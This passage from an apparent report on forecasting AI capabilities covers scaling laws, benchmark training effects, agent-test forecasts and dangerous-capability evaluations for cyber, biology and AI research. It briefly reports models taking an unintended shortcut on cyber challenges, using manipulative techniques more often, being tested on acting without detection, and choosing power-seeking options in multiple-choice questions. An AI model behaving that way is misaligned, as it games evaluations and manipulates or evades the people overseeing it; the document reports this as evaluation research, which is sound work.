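Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and committed to checking them on later models. By 1 September they had 20 new models to check, from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times the compute of Llama 2 7B. The forecasts held up well on the emergent tasks and were reasonable on GSM8K, though a bit off when models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Registering predictions in advance is a good practice that few forecasters in this field follow. But some of these predictions were probably easy, because the formulas put a model as strong as Llama 3.1 405B near the top of the curve, where errors in the inputs barely change the prediction.

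A more important qualification is that Ruan and colleagues forecast GPT-4's score as an agent from GPT-4's own scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the other standard tests. They couldn't have used the middle equation, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute. The registered predictions also used the new models' standard scores. These experiments show that a forecaster can predict a difficult test from easier ones once a model exists. The team added clarifications to the paper in July 2024 to emphasise this point, and they list as a limitation that the method doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pretraining.

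### The efficiency of a new recipe

Before a run, the developer knows the planned compute but not the model's test scores, so it has to calculate S(m) from the middle equation. That requires θ(f) and ν(f), which nobody knows for a new recipe.

Ruan and colleagues' published formulas show how much this matters. One of them predicts accuracy on GSM8K when models reason step by step. For Llama 2 models it is

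accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.04 × log₁₀ C − 5.53))

with C in units of 10^21 FLOP. Another version of the formula uses a model's scores on seven other tests in place of C. Applying both versions to models outside the Llama 2 family shows how wrong a forecaster would be to assume Llama 2's efficiency. The right-hand column gives the amount of Llama 2 compute that would produce the same estimated score, divided by the compute the model actually used. The accuracies are all calculated from the formulas, not measured.

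| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GSM8K forecast from compute, at Llama 2's efficiency | GSM8K estimate from the model's other test scores | Efficiency relative to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10^22 | 6% | 6% | 1.0 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 6% | 69% | 56 |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | 44% | 9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10^23 | 41% | 64% | 2.9 |

Phi-2 is an extreme case. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text generated by other models, and the total doesn't include the compute used to generate it. Even without Phi-2, the forecasts would miss by 23 points in one direction and 35 in the other.

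A developer can forecast better by assuming that its new model family will be as efficient as its last one. Qwen-72B and Qwen1.5-72B, from successive families, used the same compute, and the formula estimates 77 per cent for the older model and 80 per cent for the newer. An error of 3 or 4 points would be acceptable. But the assumption works only when the training recipe has changed little, and a developer usually launches a big run because it has found improvements, so the forecast will tend to be too low.

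The size of the error also depends on the task. If a model family is twice as efficient as the developer assumed, a forecast of 50 per cent should have been 65 per cent on GSM8K and 84 per cent on three-digit subtraction, where the curve is much steeper.

Measuring the efficiency is better than assuming it. The developer would train a few small models with the new recipe, give them the standard tests, calculate their capability numbers and extrapolate them to the planned compute. It would then use the curve from public models to convert the extrapolated number into a predicted score on the difficult test. This requires a model ladder again, but the small models only have to succeed at easy tests, because public models provide the data on the difficult one.

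This combination looks promising, but Ruan and colleagues didn't test it as a forecast of a new family. When they extrapolated scores directly from compute within a single family, they typically needed at least five models, and whether it worked still depended heavily on the task. For both Qwen1.5 and OPT, an older family from Meta, the extrapolation was accurate on one task and failed on another. They also warn that models within a family can differ in efficiency, which would keep the line from being straight.

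Another option is to ignore families and fit one curve from compute to scores across all public models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that ignoring the differences between families makes a scaling law simpler but may make it less accurate. Ruan and colleagues found this loss of accuracy on most of their tasks. The exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, where compute alone gave reasonable forecasts of the average score. They suggest that averaging over many tasks cancelled out some of the noise.

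Hu and colleagues report that NeuNeu works on families it has never seen, but only once the run is under way.

### Families that prepared for the test

A model family may look efficient partly because its training prepared it well for the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined 56 pretrained models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

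The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, none of it taken from the tests: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already received most of this practice during pretraining.

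They also recreated the gap on purpose by fine-tuning a copy of each of the larger older models. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving both groups the same further practice eliminated the gap again.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean legitimate practices such as adding question-and-answer text to pretraining data, or choosing a data mixture because small models trained on it do well on benchmarks. Memorised answers probably don't explain the gap between newer and older models. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models did better than older ones on the same questions, apparently because they had become better at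 taking multiple-choice tests.

An observational scaling law would count this practice as capability. Suppose a developer adds a lot of exam-style material to its training data. The new family's scores on the standard tests rise, which raises the law's estimate of the family's efficiency and its forecast for a hacking test, though the models may be no better at hacking. The opposite error, which is worse, can occur if the developer adds many exploit-writing exercises instead. The standard scores may hardly change, and the forecast will miss most of the improvement in hacking.

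The same problem affects the three capability dimensions. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) fine-tuned each of 61 models on practice material for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it. A single component then accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores, and for 93 per cent within one model family. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions other researchers have found may reflect how much each model had practised for particular tests. The largest models they used had 14 billion parameters, so this may not hold for frontier models.

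If they are right, Ruan and colleagues' "programming" component may partly measure how much a model family was trained on code. The component would then be hard to forecast from compute, and some of the forecasts depend heavily on it. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, a change of 0.05 in the component, equivalent to a few points on the tests it is derived from, would move a forecast from 50 to 88 per cent.

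In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main component is largely a stand-in for model size, and that principal component analysis fits the available benchmarks too closely because it doesn't allow for measurement error. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, with some random error. On a large sample of leaderboard results, this model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an observational scaling law did. This matters for safety because a new hacking or virology test is likely to be quite unlike the benchmarks used to calculate the capability numbers.

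Giving every model the same practice before testing it seems the best remedy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this made scores follow compute more closely. They also found, as Snell and colleagues had, that it brought out abilities in weaker models. But it requires access to each model's weights and a good supply of practice material, which for a biological-weapons test would itself be hazardous. The resulting scores also measure what a model could do after practice, so the developer would still have to estimate how much practice its own post-training will provide.

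### An upper boundary instead of an average

A developer with a strong team should expect its model to score above the average for models trained with the same compute, and for a safety decision it needs to know how far above. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* therefore estimates the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. Unlike most of Ruan and colleagues' analysis, it covers models after post-training.

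The boundary is another sigmoid:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is the compute used to pretrain the base model, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the curve, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02), so the curve lies above about 98 per cent of the scores rather than running through the middle of the data, as an ordinary fit would.

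The researchers used about 5,000 existing models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They also tested about 2,400 other models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. They estimate that the following scores are attainable at 10^24 FLOP.

| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 70% |
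| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To see how quickly the boundaries went out of date, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and measured the share of models in the next period that scored at or below it. If the boundary hadn't moved, that share would be 98 per cent. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, it was within 2 percentage points of that.

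This result is good, though slightly less impressive than it sounds. If 96 per cent of new models stay at or below the boundary, 4 per cent exceed it, which is twice as many as intended. A flat line that ignored compute also did fairly well by this measure, missing the target by an average of 3.6 points across all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

The boundary moved on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, with more new models exceeding it than expected. In a separate analysis based on model size, the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end, and the MMLU-Pro score rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Part of the rise probably came from extra compute, since developers now train small models on much more text. Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion.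 But a forecaster who relied on the early boundary for mathematics would have greatly underestimated later scores.

Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge. They were far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so post-training had much more room to raise scores. If dangerous-capability tests differ in the same way, a boundary for a written virology test might last for some time, while one for exploit writing, which depends on reasoning and practice, could be out of date within months. Nobody has shown this directly, because all six tests are ordinary benchmarks.

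*Prescriptive Scaling* acknowledges that a new type of recipe or architecture could raise the boundary at the same compute. The change would show up only after new models had exceeded the old boundary, so the first developer to use the new recipe or architecture would get no warning. The boundary also describes open models, so a company with better methods than any open developer could already be above it.

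The checks between periods also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they didn't involve extrapolation. A developer planning its largest run yet would have to extend the curve beyond the data. The mathematics results are discouraging for this purpose because the rise on MATH Level 5, from the leaderboard's boundary to the researchers' newly tested models, was mainly among models with the most compute.

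## What has been forecast for dangerous-capability tests, and how did it turn out?

Researchers have tried their forecasting methods mostly on exam questions, school mathematics and short programs. Dangerous-capability tests are harder to forecast because a model usually has to work through a long task with tools. In the newest cyber challenges described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for instance, a model has to scout a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit another flaw. Small models will nearly always score zero on such tasks, so the floor effect hides any progress they make.

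These tests also have very few items. Google DeepMind focuses on 12 hard cyber challenges, so solving one adds 8.3 percentage points to the score. MMLU, by comparison, has about 14,000 questions. DeepMind runs each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the score, like pass@k, depends heavily on the number of attempts.

Outsiders often can't see the results of dangerous-capability tests. For example, Google DeepMind has published only a preliminary total for its newest cyber challenges. Public forecasts of the scores are therefore rare, and most extrapolate the trend in the best score by any model, without using a model ladder.

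### Six ways to forecast an agent's score

The fullest public attempt is *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts scores on three tests of AI agents. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix 500 real problems from Python software projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a human expert. Cybench and RE-Bench are the most relevant to safety thresholds, because they measure skills needed for cyberattacks and automated AI research.

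Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods, all of which start from either a model's training compute or its release date. A release date doesn't make a model better, but it is a convenient stand-in for improvements in algorithms and growth in budgets. Two of the methods go directly from this input, x, to the score:

score = σ(ax + b)

σ is the sigmoid, and a and b are fitted numbers. The other four methods go through a measure of general capability, z:

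z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f)

For z, the researchers used either the main component from Ruan and colleagues' analysis of benchmark scores or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Under the usual Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the votes. Elo ratings can keep rising after benchmark scores reach their ceiling, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models on the site, which change over time.

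To forecast the best model's performance rather than the average, the researchers fitted the line from x to z only to frontier models. A model counted as frontier if no earlier model, or no model with less compute, had done better. They fitted to all the models the sigmoid from z to the score, because they expected frontier models to follow the same relation as the rest.

They also replaced each model's compute figure with the smallest amount of compute that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. They did this because developers often train a fairly small model on more text than would be efficient, since a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

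The back-test used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard that also had Elo ratings, divided into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the oldest group and used to predict the next one, then refitted with that group added to predict the one after it, and so on. The table shows the root-mean-square errors for frontier models, in percentage points. This measure gives large misses more weight than an ordinary average does.

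| Method | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A developer planning a run would mostly care about the compute column, where every method had an error of at least 10 points. Release date gave lower errors than compute in the two-step methods, but it yields the same forecast for a large planned run and a small one that finishes on the same day.

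The back-test is also fairly weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. It used six ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, and none of the agent tests. It had few frontier models to predict, and some periods were only two months long. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence on how the methods perform over longer periods.

The real forecasts used release date to predict Elo, then Elo to predict the test score. The main component of models' benchmark scores had done slightly better than Elo, but it requires a full set of scores for each model, which often isn't public. Companies also no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models.

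"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For low elicitation, the researchers gave 17 models a simple agent program with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best scores from public leaderboards, where other teams had built agents tailored to the test. Better elicitation nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, from about 33 per cent with the simple program to 62.2 per cent with the best public one. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation results, so the paper makes only one forecast for it, based on eight models' scores, which METR shared.

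### The forecasts against the results

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey of 421 people about the same tests, run at around the same time. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. The respondents were not a typical group, since most came through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

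Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores reached by the end of 2025. The closest match to the low-elicitation forecast is the "bash only" ranking on SWE-bench's own website, where every model gets the same bare command line. The programmer Simon Willison listed the results of a run in February 2026, in which Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, with 76.8 per cent.

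| Test | Pimpale, low elicitation | Result with a simple agent | Pimpale, high elicitation | Survey median | Best result by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 76.8% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | No comparable figure | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No comparable figure | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 6 points too high, a smaller error than the back-test would suggest. The low-elicitation forecast for the same benchmark was 23 points too low. For Cybench, the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low, and the survey median was 20 points too low.

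Pimpale and colleagues' method has the odds of success grow by the same factor every month, so a miss in score can be converted into months. They forecast that a simple agent would score 54 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and 90 per cent in January 2028. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 2.8 a year, which gives a score of about 76 per cent in January 2027. A simple agent reached that score by February 2026, about a year early.

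By the same calculation, the high-elicitation forecast was about six months too slow for Cybench and perhaps three months too fast for SWE-bench Verified. These figures are rough because the calculation treats the published dates for reaching 90 per cent as points on the same curve as the January scores.

The low-elicitation forecast probably missed mainly because reasoning models arrived. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their curves to models from before companies began training models to reason at length, and they warned that this could make even the high-elicitation forecasts too low. The 76.8 per cent came from a model on a high reasoning setting, so a "simple agent" in 2026 was using far more computing time than one in early 2025.

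Pimpale and colleagues' low- and high-elicitation forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart, and they suggested that hardly anyone had yet tried to get good results on the test. The high-elicitation forecast was therefore not really based on strong elicitation, and a curve fitted to those scores would miss the gains from people making more effort.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that survey respondents left and found other reasons why they underestimated Cybench scores. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others expected the test to be hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. On Cybench, 70 per cent of the ranges contained it, compared with 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, so respondents were overconfident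 on the hacking test and slightly underconfident on the coding test.

Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score of 1.13 was not measured under the conditions the forecast assumed. It covers only five of the seven tasks, because Google DeepMind left out two that require internet access. The model also had 16 attempts of two hours each, and on most tasks only its best attempt counted. Comparing its score with the forecast of 0.73 therefore exaggerates the forecast's error. The survey median of 1.1 was very close to the score, but Epoch AI notes that newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

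Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when a model would reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation. Their central estimate was March 2026, with a 95 per cent range from October 2025 to September 2027. insidejob.pages.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an unofficial ranking, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9 per cent in April. The forecast looks excellent, but its apparent accuracy depends on one model. The runner-up scored 85 per cent, and Anthropic hadn't made Mythos Preview generally available. If Anthropic had kept the result private, the forecast would have looked too early.

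The central estimate for reaching 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent was January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists three models above 96 per cent on 1 September 2026, all using the same minimal program, so the predicted date was at least 16 months too late. Part of the rise in scores may be specific to the test, since Epoch AI reports that many companies optimise their models for SWE-bench. The central estimate for an expert-level score of 1 on RE-Bench was December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro reached that score 13 months earlier, under generous conditions. That is within the 95 per cent range, but the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, too wide to be much use for planning.

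### Forecasting when models will cross a threshold

Gemini 3 Pro beat the expert baseline on RE-Bench, but Google DeepMind judged its result to be substantially below even the alert threshold for automated AI research. The company sets an alert threshold below a critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold) to flag models that might reach that level before the next assessment.

In late 2023, Google DeepMind also asked superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting world events, when frontier models would reach some critical capability levels. The forecasts were part of the work on dangerous-capability evaluations that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from the project, reports that the superforecasters generally expected short timelines, with dates of 2025 or 2027 for some levels.

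The 2025 forecasts were too early for Google DeepMind's models, by the company's own judgement. It tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and found that the model hadn't reached any critical capability level. But its models had come close enough to cause concern. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company also couldn't rule out at first that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, though further analysis persuaded it that the model hadn't.

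These forecasts are hard to score because the thresholds have changed. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro was below the new alert threshold for those weapons, even though an older model had reached the previous one. The superforecasters were also asked about frontier models in general, not only Google's. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 makes forecasts of 2025 to 2027 look reasonable, but OpenAI used a different definition.

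The cyber test quickly became less useful as models improved. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but experts thought it could probably have solved them properly. Google DeepMind had expected the challenges to become too easy and had prepared 13 more realistic ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these from start to finish, and the company relied on this result in concluding that the model was below the critical level.

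If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a score of zero would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a model that could solve a fifth of all such attacks. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to its model card, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

The Google DeepMind talk describes a possible way to learn from failures like these. Suppose a model can't complete a task alone, but can when a human expert chooses the best of eight suggestions at one difficult step. That choice supplies at most three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no decisions. If a later model needs only one bit of help, it has made measurable progress, even though both models score zero without help.

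When choosing between suggestions isn't enough, researchers can measure the probability that the model assigns to a human's solution. They hoped to plot how much help models needed over time and estimate when they would need none. The speaker said in 2024 that very little work was being done on this question.

The results were clearer for OpenAI's thresholds, because the survey asked whether the company would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium, 65 per cent that model autonomy would do the same, and 30 per cent that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would go from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The mean squared error of the forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters,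 but they did worse here than on benchmark scores.

Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for biology. They doubted that a model could help anyone invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the threshold also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon models would provide it. Epoch AI adds that another study found that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

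A few forecasts are still open. In *Dates that Google reports an AI reached these machine learning R&D risk levels* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the central estimate was that Google would report an AI reaching its first thresholds for automated AI research in February 2029. Only six people had contributed forecasts.

### The cyber trend that broke

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI measures task length by estimating how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

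In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The difference matters a lot for planning, as the table shows.

| Estimated doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to go from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 39 months |
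| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 23 months |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend. The six longest tasks in AISI's test suite would each take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

AISI can't give a precise horizon for either model because its tasks aren't long enough to show where the models start to fail. It published these results in May 2026, less than eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. If the horizon had risen from 16 minutes to eight hours in that time, a rough calculation suggests progress would have been about 15 months ahead of the faster trend and 31 months ahead of the slower one.

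This probably overstates the miss, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time. If the best horizon had already been one hour, reaching eight hours would have taken 14 months on the faster trend and 24 on the slower one, making the models about 6 and 16 months early. Completing six particular tasks also doesn't prove that a model has an eight-hour horizon on hacking tasks in general. But a miss of at least half a year seems likely.

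AISI says explicitly that its curve isn't a prediction, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. But the usual checks would have given little warning to anyone who used the curve to forecast. Leaving out any single earlier model still gave an estimated doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This shows that no one model was responsible for the trend, but it can't show whether the next model will follow it.

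AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its measurements are also limited because it timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and few experts had attempted the six longest. The token limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

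AISI's simulated network attacks, which it calls cyber ranges, support the view that the jump was real. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small corporate network without active defences. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The version AISI tested earlier never completed Cooling Tower, so even a forecast that names the right model can be wrong about a later version of it.

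Forecasts of general software ability had a similar problem in early 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a mid-January forecast of how long a software task models would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast already looked clearly too low.

### Do dangerous abilities rise with general ability?

There is much more data on general ability than on any specific dangerous ability, so general ability is easier to forecast. If the two rise together, a general forecast could replace a specific one. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) studied a related question and found that scores on many safety benchmarks, though not all, correlate strongly with general capability and training compute.

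Hacking ability seems to track general ability fairly closely. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that cyberattack skills are increasingly a by-product of improvements in autonomy and programming. Consistent with this, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, close to its estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. A developer that expects its next model to be much better at programming should therefore expect it to be much better at hacking too.

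The connection is much weaker in other areas. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with its Gemini 2.5 models covers several kinds of danger.

| What the test measures | Change from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Hard cyber challenges | From 6 to 11 out of 12 |
| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | Roughly double on two tasks, similar on the other three |
| Planning molecular cloning experiments | Notable improvement |
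| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | No statistically significant change |
| Changing people's beliefs and behaviour | No statistically significant change |
| Acting without detection | Similar overall, much lower on one challenge |
| Understanding its own situation | Similar, with gains on two challenges |

A forecaster who knew that Gemini 3 Pro would be much stronger overall and raised every forecast by the same amount would have been right about hacking but wrong about most of the other capabilities. Even two biology tests had different results. Small samples may explain some of the flat results; the stealth score, for example, comes from only four challenges. But the manipulation study had 610 participants and still found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, but there was no sign that this made it more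 effective.

OpenAI's models also improved unevenly. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, scores rose sharply on exploit tests but only slightly on virology tests.

A strong correlation between two scores over several years may only mean that everything was improving at once, as with the match between loss and ability on OpenAI's chart. A developer needs to know whether the two scores will rise together between its current model and its next one, which is much harder to determine.

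In their back-test, Pimpale and colleagues gave the sigmoid each model's actual general capability, so it had to predict only the score on a particular benchmark. The error was still 6.8 percentage points with the main component as the measure of general capability and 8.0 with Elo. These were ordinary benchmarks, which probably have more in common with one another than with a test of virology or stealth. The two measures also agree imperfectly: Elo accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in the main component, so predicting the main component from Elo leaves a typical error about half as large as the spread between models.

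So a general forecast is a reasonable starting point for hacking, especially if it includes programming and agent tasks. For biology, manipulation and stealth, there is too little evidence to rely on a general forecast, and a developer would need to extrapolate results on those specific tests.

### Rare failures of an existing model

Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how often an existing model will do something dangerous when it gets far more queries than its developer could test. The method extrapolates from a few queries to many, whereas a pre-training forecast extrapolates from small models to one that nobody has trained.

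It works by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the dangerous behaviour. A request for instructions to make a toxic gas might get a refusal nearly every time but a useful answer once in a million attempts. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these follow a power law:

−log Q(n) = A/n^c

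Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, and A and c are fitted constants. In an invented example, Q is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The negative natural logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm by two-thirds. The formula predicts that Q will be about one in 460 for 10,000 queries and one in 60 for 100,000. A developer that tested only 1,000 queries could easily have seen no failures and concluded that the model was safe.

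In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Jones and colleagues tested whether results from a small number of queries could forecast the risk over many more. They used requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. They also forecast how likely models were to choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

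A forecast that is off by a factor of ten would be useless for a benchmark score but can be acceptable for a very small probability, where the developer mainly wants to know whether to expect one failure or a thousand. The forecasts are sensitive to the sample because they use only its ten riskiest queries. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but a determined attacker probably won't.

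## How much do post-training, tools and new methods change the result?

The forecast for a simple agent on SWE-bench Verified was 23 points too low, mainly because companies had begun training models to reason at length. A forecast based on pretraining can go wrong in the same way, since much of what makes a model dangerous is added after pretraining.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer predicts its next model's pretraining loss exactly, and the base model writes a working exploit in 2 per cent of attempts, as expected from that loss. Reinforcement learning (RL) then raises the success rate to 10 per cent, and adding a debugger raises it to 20 per cent. An attacker who can make ten attempts now has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 18 per cent using the base model. The loss forecast did not account for most of this risk, even though it was exact. Similarly,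 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses on OpenAI's code but very different abilities.

### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Companies have increased the compute they use for RL very quickly, and a forecast based only on pretraining compute leaves this out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. They add that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

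Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether RL results follow a predictable curve. They fitted this formula:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used for RL so far, and R₀ is the score before RL. A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems.

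For example, a model might start at 20 per cent and have a ceiling of 61 per cent, with M at 4,000 GPU-hours and B at 2. These numbers are illustrative, though the ceiling and B are close to some values the team measured.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.4% |
| 2,000 | 28.2% |
| 4,000 | 40.5% |
| 8,000 | 52.8% |
| 16,000 | 58.6% |
| 32,000 | 60.4% |

Doubling compute from 4,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours adds 12 points, but doubling it from 16,000 to 32,000 adds less than 2. A developer that had seen only the first two rows could easily underestimate the rise, while one that had seen only the last two might conclude that more RL would add little. That conclusion would be true only for that model and recipe.

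In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured how often the model solved them. They fitted the curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the noisy beginning, and used it to predict scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the score at 45,000. The later results followed both predictions closely. A run that combined mathematics and code also followed its predicted curves.

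This is good evidence that RL can be predictable, but the forecasts extended only to two to three times the compute. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's coding results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. The RL forecasts also relied on the early part of the same run, so a developer forecasting the second half of a run from the first would already have used half the compute.

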